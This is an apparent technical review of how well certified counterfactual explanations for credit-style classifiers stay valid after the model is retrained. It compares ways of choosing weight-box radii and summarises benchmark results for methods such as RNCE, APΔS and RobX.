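A bank could reduce the measured distance between the old and new models by first reordering the new model's hidden units to match the old ones. Reordering doesn't change a model's decisions, so a certificate for a weight box also covers every reordered copy of each model in the box. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, so the bank would need a search algorithm. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) explains one such algorithm, weight matching, which looks for the order that minimises the 2-norm distance between two models.

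Researchers developed such algorithms to study whether independently trained networks are alike. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that, after reordering, error stayed nearly constant along the straight line in weight space between two independently trained image classifiers. This result does not limit the length of the line. A certificate requires every weight to be within δ, so one badly matched unit is enough to break this condition. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), weight matching also relies on the larger weights, which appear later in training, so it may work less well on small, briefly trained networks.

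Rescaling is a bigger problem because it changes which counterfactuals pass. In the original network, the counterfactual [3, 1] has a lowest margin of 1.25 at a radius of 0.05. Scaling both hidden units by 10 leaves the base model's decisions unchanged but shrinks its output weights to 0.1 and −0.1, so a shift of 0.05 is half their size. The lowest margin then falls to −0.10, and the counterfactual loses its certificate. The result therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

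### Two ways of choosing the radius

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues trained a base model on one half of each dataset and retrained it incrementally on growing shares of the other half. For each share, they trained five models and recorded the largest weight change. They then kept the largest radius at which at least 50 test inputs still had the same class on every model within that radius. The radii ranged from 0.02 to 0.11 and reflect how firmly the base model classified its original inputs. They were not chosen to cover retraining on the whole second half, which always moved the weights further.

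Jiang and colleagues (2024) propose two strategies. The first, for incremental retraining, is to measure the weight change directly. The distance between the old and new weights generally grew with the amount of new data, with some fluctuation, and reached about 0.3. Their experiments used the distance after retraining on 10% of the second half of the data. They suggest developers could link each radius to a period of time, based on how quickly new data arrive. A bank, for example, could then put an expiry date on its certificates.

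The radius is the average distance over five retrained models, so unless all five distances are equal, at least one of those models lies outside the box. Using the largest distance would be safer, but a sixth run of the same kind would still have a one-in-six chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 runs, and the next batch of data would still have to resemble the batches already tested.

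The second strategy is for retraining from scratch, where the paper accepts that no realistic bound on the weights exists. It treats δ as a setting to tune:

1. Train ten new models from scratch, five on both halves of the data and five on the first half with 1% of the records removed.
2. Generate counterfactuals for a validation set with RNCE, the search through training records, at a very small δ.
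3. Count how many of them are valid on all the new models.
4. If the share is below 100%, raise δ and repeat steps 2 and 3.

The table compares the radii from the two strategies, for neural networks and for logistic regression.

| Dataset | Network, measured | Network, tuned | Logistic, measured | Logistic, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.061 | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| COMPAS | 0.079 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
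| Give Me Some Credit | 0.091 | 0.02 | 0.079 | 0.06 |
| HELOC | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.07 |

For neural networks, the tuned radius was the same on every dataset and smaller than the measured one, although retraining from scratch is the more drastic change. The tuned radius corresponds to incremental retraining on only about 2% of the second half. The tuned δ therefore sets a safety margin rather than describing how far the weights move. A larger δ forces the search to find counterfactuals with a larger margin on the base model, and tuning stops when that margin is large enough for the ten new models.

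Jiang and colleagues take the small tuned radius as confirmation that Δ-robustness is conservative. That would follow if the ten retrained models were inside the box, but networks trained from scratch are probably far outside a box of radius 0.02. If so, a counterfactual's validity on the retrained models does not show whether it would stay valid on models inside the box.

A tuned radius also doesn't guarantee that the next retrained model will stay within it. On COMPAS, every counterfactual from the MILP wrapper had a certificate at radius 0.02, but only 99.8% of the checks on retrained models succeeded. Since the certificates are sound, the retrained model must have left the box in each failed check.

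Logistic regression has no hidden units to swap or rescale, so its weights are easier to compare. Its measured radius was still sometimes too small. On COMPAS, RNCE's counterfactuals at the measured radius of 0.01 were valid in only 86% of checks on retrained models, some of them trained from scratch. The tuned radius was eight times as large.

Both strategies need data that the bank does not yet have when it gives its advice. For tuning, Jiang and colleagues suggest instead using models trained with a few old records removed. These models capture the variation between training runs but not a change in the applicants. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* argues more broadly that bounds on parameters can be hard to estimate and too restrictive in practice.

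### Counterfactuals that survived beyond their radius

When Marzari and colleagues retrained on both halves of the data, the weights moved further than the 2022 radii allowed on all four datasets. The next table adds the validity figures from the 2022 paper, based on 50 counterfactuals per dataset. "Nearest" means counterfactuals from the MILP method without a robustness check, and "certified" means those from the wrapper around that method.

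| Dataset | Certified radius | Weights moved by | Nearest, still valid | Certified, still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0% | 100% |
| Air pollution (no2) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 32% | 100% |
| SBA loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 4% | 100% |
| German credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 74% | 100% |

Every certified counterfactual remained valid after retraining, even on German credit, where at least one weight moved about 26 times as far as the certificate covered. Slack in the certificates does not explain this. On the diabetes and SBA data, the exact worst-case radius of these counterfactuals averaged 0.11, so some model just outside the certified box would invalidate a typical one. Retraining moved the weights more than twice that far without invalidating any of them.

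One reason is that the weight changes in an ordinary retrained model partly cancel instead of all working against the applicant. In the nine-parameter network, [2.9, 2] is barely certified at a radius of 0.05. If we draw models at random from a box with 2.5 times that radius, only about one in forty assigns it to the undesired class. Unlike these random draws, the retrained models were fitted to data that included the half used to train the base model. If many records near the counterfactual belong to the desired class, training on them again tends to keep the margin there positive, however far the weights move.

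The data may also have changed very little. Marzari and colleagues describe shuffling each dataset before splitting it, which would give both halves the same mix of cases. Jiang and colleagues report the same validity figures, but describe splitting the two loan datasets at a known shift and shuffling only the other two. If the loan data were shuffled too, it would be much less surprising that counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining.

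The nearest counterfactuals are a useful comparison because they had almost no margin to protect them. They held up best on German credit, where the weights moved furthest, and worst on the diabetes data. Across these four datasets, the distance the weights moved did not predict how well the counterfactuals held up. The infinity norm measures only the largest change in any one weight, and German credit has 72 input variables after encoding. A weight attached to a rare category could move by 1.28 yet affect hardly any decisions.

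Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case certificates may be too strict in practice. Their results for APΔS, which checks sampled models, give this some support. At the same radii, all its counterfactuals survived on three datasets and 94% survived on German credit, although they lay closer to the original inputs. But the experiment tested the 200 certified counterfactuals on only four retrained models, one per dataset. If retraining had shifted one model's decision boundary toward the counterfactuals, many could have failed together. The experiment shows that a larger margin protected applicants against these four models, but not that a certificate at 0.05 protects against a weight change of 1.28.

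### One pass of updates or a new start

Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the radius separately for incremental retraining and for new initial weights. For incremental retraining, they made ten copies of the base model and updated each with a single pass over its own random resample of a reserved pool of records. The radius was the largest weight change among the ten copies.

The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size. A weight therefore usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, however large its gradient. The learning rate was 0.001 and each step used eight records, so we can compare the measured radii with the number of steps.

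| Dataset | Records in the pool | Steps | Steps × learning rate | Measured radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 57 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.0075–0.0077 |
| Diabetes | 76 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.0096–0.0098 |
| Wine | 649 | 82 | 0.082 | 0.034–0.050 |
| HELOC | 829 | 104 | 0.104 | 0.047–0.049 |

On the two small datasets, the radius is almost exactly the number of steps times the learning rate, so at least one weight must have moved in the same direction at nearly every step. These radii depend mostly on how long the bank trains and its learning rate. A learning rate of 0.002 would have roughly doubled them on the same records.

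Even these short updates moved the weights further than 0.005, the radius that the benchmark used for RNCE. The worst-case certificates for that radius therefore did not cover even one pass over the new records on any of the four datasets.

When Kostrzewa and Zięba instead used ten models with independent initial weights, the radius rose to between 0.62 and 0.71 on the breast cancer data and between 0.89 and 0.96 on the diabetes data. Different initial weights must account for part of this. The base models trained for at most 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so each weight would normally end within about 0.3 of where it started. Two runs from the same start would therefore end at most about 0.6 apart.

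At these larger radii, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the 15 requests on each dataset. Random changes of up to 0.6 or more are large compared with most weights in a network of this size, and all 1,378 sampled copies must assign the counterfactual to the desired class. Models retrained from new initial weights were very different from these random copies. In the main benchmark, a new initialisation changed only 4.6% of test predictions on average.

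When a model is retrained from scratch, its new weights are unlikely to fall inside a box small enough to allow any certification. Enlarging the box to include them also brings in networks that no training run would produce. Kostrzewa and Zięba draw the milder conclusion that a parameter radius is meaningful only relative to the process that produced it.

### Deriving a radius from the training procedure

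Abstract gradient training uses interval arithmetic to bound all the weights that training could reach, rather than measuring a few runs. It starts from fixed initial weights and a stated limit on how the data may differ. At each step, it computes an interval for every entry of the gradient, covering all permitted data and all weights reachable so far. It then multiplies these intervals by the learning rate and uses them to widen the intervals for the weights. The final intervals are guaranteed to contain the trained weights.

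*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) proves such a result for adding or removing up to k people's records, given the initial weights, batch size, number of epochs and learning rate. *FullCert* (2024) covers training data that an attacker has altered within set limits, and then passes a test input through all the models that could result. This is almost the same as the interval check of Jiang and colleagues, except that the intervals come from training instead of a chosen δ. The test input could be a counterfactual. The intervals would differ from weight to weight, but the MILP check can use each weight's own endpoints.

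The method suits retraining after a few deletions better than retraining on new applicants. If a few customers ask the bank to delete their records, k is small and known, and the bank can repeat the original run with the same initial weights. The analysis of Sosnin and colleagues also assumes a fixed data order, so the bank would have to keep each remaining record in its original batch. A new random seed would change both the initial weights and the data order. Retraining on next year's applicants is harder still, because nearly all the new records are unknown and k is as large as the new dataset.

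The intervals can also become far too wide. Suppose a model's single weight w is its prediction of an outcome y, and each training step replaces w with w − 0.1(w − y). The first outcome could be anything between 0 and 1, and the next 50 are known. After the first step, w lies in an interval of width 0.1. Each later step shrinks the true range of w by a tenth, to a width of about 0.0005 after 50 more steps. But interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w in the update as independent, which is known as the dependency problem, so the calculated interval grows by a tenth at each step instead, to a width of about 11.7.

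*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that its approximations can make the reachable set significantly looser, though they remain sound, and *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) calls interval bounds generally loose. Sosnin and colleagues describe polytopes, regions with flat faces that can represent how weights depend on one another, but these require solving a set of optimisation problems at every training step. An exact calculation is intractable for large models. The approach is therefore most promising for short runs with few changed records, where the weights also move least.

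For short incremental updates, the optimiser's update rule gives a simpler bound. With Adam's usual settings and a fresh start, a weight can move by at most about 1.04 times the learning rate in any of the first ten steps. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.001 therefore cannot move any weight by more than about 0.0104, whatever the new records contain. A certificate at this radius would cover every possible outcome of the diabetes update above. In the nine-parameter network, getting this certificate would only require moving the counterfactual from [2, 2] to about [2.16, 2].

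The bound weakens as training continues, because the limit for a single step eventually rises to about seven times the learning rate. A bank that wants to train for longer could instead check the weights after each step and move any that have left the box back to its edge. The certificates would then hold by construction, but the new model might fit the new data less well, particularly after a recession, when the bank most needs the model to change.

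If the bank prefers to retrain freely, it can still measure how far the weights have moved before it deploys the new model. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2022 that a shift beyond the stated set would at least alert the bank. If every weight is within δ of its old value, all the certificates issued at that radius still hold, and the bank doesn't need to recheck any applicant. Otherwise, it has to run the new model on each outstanding counterfactual to find out which are no longer valid.

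## Certified counterfactuals tested on retrained models

Researchers test certified counterfactuals by changing the model and counting how many counterfactuals remain valid. The number of changed models matters more than the number of counterfactuals, because one shift of the decision boundary can invalidate many counterfactuals at once. Tests of weight-box certificates have used between one retrained model per dataset and 1,000 changed models.

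### One retrained model per dataset

Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested counterfactuals on retrained models using four datasets of 500 to 2,102 records. Every counterfactual from the MILP wrapper remained valid after retraining, compared with 0% to 74% of the nearest counterfactuals.

The certified counterfactuals required larger changes to the input. On the diabetes data, the average distance rose from 0.049 to 0.212, and the average LOF score, which ranges from −1 for outliers to +1 for inliers, fell from 0.96 to −0.48. On the SBA loan data, the distance rose from 0.007 to 0.018 and the LOF score fell from 0.56 to −0.88. The effect was smaller on the German credit data, where the distance rose from 0.024 to 0.031 and there were no outliers.

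Some counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining without a certificate. On the SBA data, the 2017 gradient method produced counterfactuals at the same average distance as the certified ones, 0.018. Jiang and colleagues report that almost none of the gradient method's counterfactuals passed the robustness check, even at a tenth of the target radius. Yet 92% were valid before retraining and 92% were valid afterwards.

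Marzari and colleagues followed the same design to test APΔS. Only German credit separated it from the MILP wrapper, because every counterfactual from both methods survived on the other datasets:

| Check used in the search | Average distance | Valid after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 37 of 50 |
| APΔS | 0.028 | 47 of 50 |
| MILP | 0.031 | 50 of 50 |

Each increase in distance kept more counterfactuals valid after retraining, but distance alone is not enough. On the diabetes data, ROAR's counterfactuals were about as far from the original inputs (0.078) as those from APΔS (0.077), yet only 14% of ROAR's were valid after retraining, compared with all of those from APΔS.

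The comparison has another weakness besides the single retrained model. For every method except APΔS, the results Marzari and colleagues report are identical to those from 2022. They probably reused the old figures, in which case APΔS may have been tested on a different retrained network from the other methods.

### Fifteen retrained models

The 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues used larger datasets and 15 retrained models, some trained from scratch and others updated incrementally. Each method generated counterfactuals for 20 inputs, and the researchers repeated this five times, so each average covers 1,500 checks.

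The table gives the validity after retraining, then the average distance. Jiang and colleagues measured the larger radius from incremental updates and got values between 0.040 and 0.091. ST-CE is their name for a method by Hamman and colleagues that selects training records by the practical stability score. The score has no guarantee.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
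| Nearest counterfactual | 48.5% / 0.009 | 25.6% / 0.019 | 63.3% / 0.016 | 22.0% / 0.014 |
| MILP wrapper, radius 0.02 | 100% / 0.021 | 99.8% / 0.035 | 100% / 0.022 | 100% / 0.031 |
| MILP wrapper, larger radius | 100% / 0.051 | 100% / 0.096 | 100% / 0.032 | 100% / 0.049 |
| Nearest approved record | 76.1% / 0.032 | 43.3% / 0.028 | 88.9% / 0.029 | 35.9% / 0.053 |
| RNCE, radius 0.02 | 100% / 0.057 | 100% / 0.039 | 100% / 0.040 | 100% / 0.083 |
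| ST-CE | 98.7% / 0.046 | 99.9% / 0.039 | 100% / 0.041 | 100% / 0.078 |

The nearest counterfactuals and those from the MILP wrapper come from the same base method, so the difference between them shows the effect of searching for a certificate. The search raised the share that survived retraining from between 22% and 63% to nearly 100%, but increased the distance from the original input by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3. Validity also became more consistent. On Adult, it had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the five repetitions for the nearest counterfactuals and did not vary for the certified ones.

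The perfect scores are partly due to tuning. Jiang and colleagues had tuned the radius of 0.02 on models retrained from scratch, so good results on more models of that kind are to be expected. They did not choose the larger radii by validity, so this objection does not apply to those. But the larger radii put the MILP wrapper's counterfactuals 1.5 to 2.7 times as far from the original inputs as the radius of 0.02 did, and the only visible benefit was the last 0.2 percentage points of validity on COMPAS.

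They also made the wrapper's counterfactuals less plausible. On HELOC, the average LOF score (values near 1 are best) was 1.40 for the nearest counterfactuals, 1.94 at radius 0.02 and 3.04 at the larger radius. RNCE, which returns real records, scored 1.04 and 1.13 at the same two radii.

#### Surviving without a certificate

ST-CE matched the certified methods almost exactly, although only 226 of its 400 counterfactuals would have received a certificate at radius 0.02, and far fewer at the larger radius. The next table compares ST-CE with RBR, a 2022 method. RBR models the approved and refused inputs near the boundary as smooth distributions and looks for a counterfactual that tolerates limited shifts in those distributions.

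| Dataset | ST-CE, certifiable at 0.02 | ST-CE, certifiable at the larger radius | ST-CE, valid after retraining | RBR, certifiable at 0.02 | RBR, valid after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% | 4% | 98.7% | 0% | 90.1% |
| COMPAS | 74% | 0% | 99.9% | 38% | 98.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 92% | 6% | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| HELOC | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 58.7% |

Only 10 of ST-CE's 400 counterfactuals passed the check at the larger radius, but on every dataset at least 98.7% of the checks on retrained models succeeded. On Adult, when the wrapper around the 2017 gradient method aimed for the larger radius, none of its counterfactuals passed, but all of them remained valid after retraining.

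Failing the check is a poor predictor of whether a counterfactual will fail in use. None of RBR's counterfactuals passed the check on Adult or HELOC, yet nine in ten on Adult and fewer than six in ten on HELOC remained valid after retraining. One reason is that the check is based on the most harmful model in the box, and training rarely produces a model like it.

Passing certification is a better sign, provided the radius is large enough. The radius was too small for logistic regression on COMPAS, where only 86% of RNCE's certified counterfactuals stayed valid on retrained models, or 78% with the optional line search.

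Jiang and colleagues also ran a small test with three classes. On the Iris flower data, 75% of the nearest records from the desired class remained valid, compared with all of RNCE's counterfactuals, but RNCE's average distance was larger, at 0.438 rather than 0.393. On Californian housing data, validity was 18% for the nearest records and 100% for RNCE, with average distances of 0.032 and 0.053.

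### Eight kinds of change

In the experiments so far, researchers tested their own method on changes they chose themselves. The benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba tests six robust methods and two simple baselines on the same changes. It trains five base networks, differing only in their initial weights, on each of four datasets with 569 to 8,291 records. It then creates 200 changed models for each base network, 25 of each of eight kinds.

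No method had access to these models while generating or tuning its counterfactuals. Each method received the same 3,093 refused inputs, so testing a method that returned a counterfactual for every input took over 600,000 checks.

The table shows how each kind of change was made and the share of test predictions that it altered, averaged over the datasets.

| Kind of change | Construction | Predictions altered |
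|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Random resample of the training records | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Different width or depth | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Different random seed | 4.57% |
| Label update | Random flips of 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels | 3.69% |
| Training settings | Different optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
| Data addition | 25% to 100% of a reserved pool of records | 2.18% |
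| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% of the records removed | 1.87% |
| Weight perturbation | Random changes with a largest component of 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

Weight perturbation is the only kind of model change tested that resembles the change sets of RNCE and APΔS, and it altered the fewest predictions. Bootstrap retraining altered about five times as many.

The next table gives each method's average validity over all eight kinds of change and its average distance. Validity counts only counterfactuals that were valid on the base model. Distance is the average change per feature, measured in units of the feature's typical spread, so it isn't comparable with the distances above.

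| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 gradient method | 67.8% / 1.16 | 58.6% / 0.45 | 60.2% / 0.31 | 52.1% / 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5% / 0.69 | 83.5% / 0.28 | 95.7% / 0.24 | 94.7% / 0.36 |
| RBR | 77.1% / 1.10 | 81.7% / 0.54 | 76.5% / 0.33 | 66.8% / 0.49 |
| ROAR | 94.9% / 1.23 | 93.2% / 1.31 | 93.1% / 0.41 | 92.7% / 0.48 |
| Nearest approved record | 94.8% / 1.55 | 85.9% / 1.20 | 82.0% / 0.72 | 83.1% / 0.86 |
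| RNCE, radius 0.005 | 98.5% / 1.57 | 97.9% / 1.34 | 98.9% / 0.86 | 99.2% / 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% / 1.86 | 99.3% / 1.13 | 97.1% / 0.53 | 97.8% / 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% / 1.92 | 100% / 1.36 | 99.9% / 0.80 | 100% / 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100% / 2.62 | 100% / 2.32 | 100% / 1.30 | 100% / 1.37 |

ROAR would serve applicants less well than its figures suggest. On the wine data, 27% of the counterfactuals it returned were already invalid on the base model. Counting those as failures lowers its validity from 93.1% to 67.8%, below that of the nearest approved records.

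#### Why APΔS collapsed on one dataset

On the breast cancer data, APΔS's counterfactuals were valid on 94% of the models with perturbed weights, but on only 16% of those with a new architecture and 11% of those with a new initialisation. After each search, Kostrzewa and Zięba tested the chosen counterfactual on a fresh sample of perturbed models, and 86% of the requests on this dataset ended with a certificate. Most of these certified counterfactuals must have failed on a typical network trained from a new seed. These failures do not contradict the certificates, which do not cover such networks.

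A gap between the two classes in the breast cancer data probably explains this result. The base networks reach a balanced accuracy of about 97%, so the classes are well separated and few records lie between them. Retraining can move the boundary across this gap while leaving nearly every prediction on real records unchanged. APΔS stops soon after it crosses the boundary, so its counterfactuals probably lie in the gap, where moving the boundary can invalidate them.

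A validity of 11% is also far below the 50% that a coin toss would give. As with the nearest counterfactuals of Hamman and colleagues, the search seems to find inputs that get the desired outcome from the base model but not from most other models.

The size of the radius probably mattered too, since APΔS did best on the wine and HELOC data, where the measured radius was more than three times as large as on the other two datasets. It achieved about 95% validity on those two, compared with RNCE's 99%, but required less than 40% as much change. An applicant might reasonably accept the lower validity in exchange for the smaller change.

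The fresh samples also confirm that success during the search does not reliably certify a counterfactual. On the wine data, APΔS returned a counterfactual for 99.8% of requests, but returned one that passed the new test for only 78.0%. Many of the rejected counterfactuals may still have met the 99.5% standard, since the test often rejects ones that meet it.

### Separating the certificate from the real record

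RNCE's validity never fell below 95% for any combination of dataset and kind of change, even far outside its certified radius of 0.005. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the models and warn that another retraining procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals.

RNCE does two things that could help. It returns a real training record, and it skips records that fail the robustness check. The nearest approved record has only the first advantage, so comparing three of the methods in the table gives a rough division of the credit:

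| Dataset | Gain from using a real record | Further gain from the check | Extra distance due to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 27 points | 4 points | 1% |
| Diabetes | 27 points | 12 points | 11% |
| Wine | 22 points | 17 points | 19% |
| HELOC | 31 points | 16 points | 10% |

The gain from using a real record is measured against the 2017 gradient method, which also differs from the nearest-record search in other ways. The gain from the check is easier to isolate, because the methods with and without it choose from the same records. The check helped on three datasets, though the records it selected were modestly farther away. It made little difference on breast cancer, where the nearest record usually passed already.

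In the same comparison in the 2024 study, the check produced a larger gain, raising validity by 11 to 64 percentage points over the nearest approved record at a radius of 0.02. The nearest records were more fragile in that study, with validity as low as 36% on HELOC.

Neither comparison shows that the proof itself caused the difference in results. The check rejects records with a small margin, and simply requiring a larger margin on the base model might have rejected mostly the same ones. Neither study includes such a rule as a baseline. The closest substitutes are ST-CE and RobX, which use only the base model's outputs around a candidate, and both did about as well as RNCE.

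### RobX and its price

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) introduces RobX, a method for models made of many decision trees. Retraining these models on nearly the same data can change their parameters a lot, so a bound on parameter change is of little use. On German credit data, leaving out one training record invalidated 27% of the counterfactuals from two existing methods and 7.5% of the nearest approved records.

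RobX scores a candidate by drawing random points around it and running the base model on them:

score = average output − standard deviation of the outputs

If the outputs average 0.85 and have a standard deviation of 0.05, the score is 0.80. If they average 0.90 but vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, the score is only 0.70, because the candidate lies in a region where the model's output changes quickly. The search has three steps:

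1. Take a counterfactual from any other method and return it if its score reaches a chosen threshold.
2. Otherwise, find the nearest approved training record whose score reaches the threshold.
3. Move the counterfactual towards that record until its score is high enough.

In the benchmark, the balanced version of RobX set the threshold at the median score of the approved training records, and the strict version set it at the 90th percentile of those scores. Both versions had at least 99.4% validity for every kind of change on every dataset, which made RobX the most consistent method.

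RobX's thresholds help explain why. On HELOC, the balanced threshold was about 0.74, so the outputs around a counterfactual had to average at least that much, a margin of about 1. On breast cancer, the threshold was at least 0.989, a margin of about 4.5. RobX needed 22% more change than RNCE on breast cancer, but about the same or slightly less on the other three datasets. The strict version increased the distance by another 36–71%, even though the balanced version left almost nothing to improve.

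A low threshold removes the advantage. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* tried thresholds from 0.5 upwards and kept those at which RobX found a valid counterfactual for each of 100 validation inputs. It then tested the lowest and highest of these thresholds on 30 models, each trained on a resample of records not used for the base model.

| Model and dataset | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold | Increase in distance |
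|---|---|---|---|
| Network, diabetes | 77.0% | 92.6% | 2.7 times |
| Network, HELOC | 78.6% | 96.8% | 2.4 times |
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 41.3% | 73.8% | 2.9 times |
| Logistic regression, HELOC | 43.3% | 99.6% | 3.6 times |

The first figure for networks on the diabetes dataset partly reflects failures before any retraining, since 13% of those counterfactuals were already invalid on the base model. The paper attributes the other poor results to badly calibrated outputs, which make RobX's scores unreliable. A threshold near 0.5 also leaves little margin for changes in the model. A bank could not tell from the threshold alone what share of its counterfactuals would stay valid after retraining.

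The paper's own method, CROCE, gives the bank more direct control. It trains 40 models on resampled data and fits a generative model to the records at each level of agreement among the 40 models. It then searches for a counterfactual where agreement is high, but it has no formal guarantee. When the required average output of the 40 models was 0.9, 99.4% of CROCE's counterfactuals for networks remained valid on the diabetes data and 97.7% on HELOC. Their distance on HELOC was similar to that of RobX's counterfactuals at its highest threshold.

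### Conditions the experiments did not test

The benchmark's changes were mild. All the records came from random splits of one dataset, so the new applicants resembled the old ones, and the added data never exceeded about a fifth of the training set. Every retrained model reused the base model's random seed, except those with a new initialisation. A bank could easily change the seed, the data and the training settings at once.

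BetaRCE's results suggest how much such conditions matter. Its validity on HELOC was 97.8% in the benchmark but 79.2% for networks trained entirely on unseen records. The two experiments also used different networks and dataset versions, so the retraining may not account for the whole gap.

The benchmark's features are all numeric and can all be changed, so it provides little evidence about applicants with fixed or categorical characteristics, who may be unable to match a real record or reach a larger margin. Kostrzewa and Zięba also did not measure plausibility.

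None of these experiments tested the distinctive advantage of a worst-case certificate, protection against the most harmful model in the box. The benchmark perturbed the weights in random directions, and random changes largely cancel out. To test this protection, researchers would have to search the box for models that invalidate each uncertified counterfactual, then check whether any plausible retraining run leads to such a model.

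All these studies also simulated their updates. Kostrzewa and Zięba list the original tests of six robust methods, and in every case the developers retrained the models themselves. Some, including ROAR's, used data from a later period or another place, which comes closer to a real update. Duell and Fan imitated a series of updates by adding 1% of a dataset at a time, and the example in their paper follows a single counterfactual.

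None of these studies tests counterfactuals on successive versions of a model that a lender deployed. A bank that keeps its old models could run such a test without waiting for new applicants. It would generate counterfactuals for an archived version, with and without certificates, and run each later version on them. Unlike a simulated update, this test would reflect the changes in applicants, software and policy that led the bank to replace its models.
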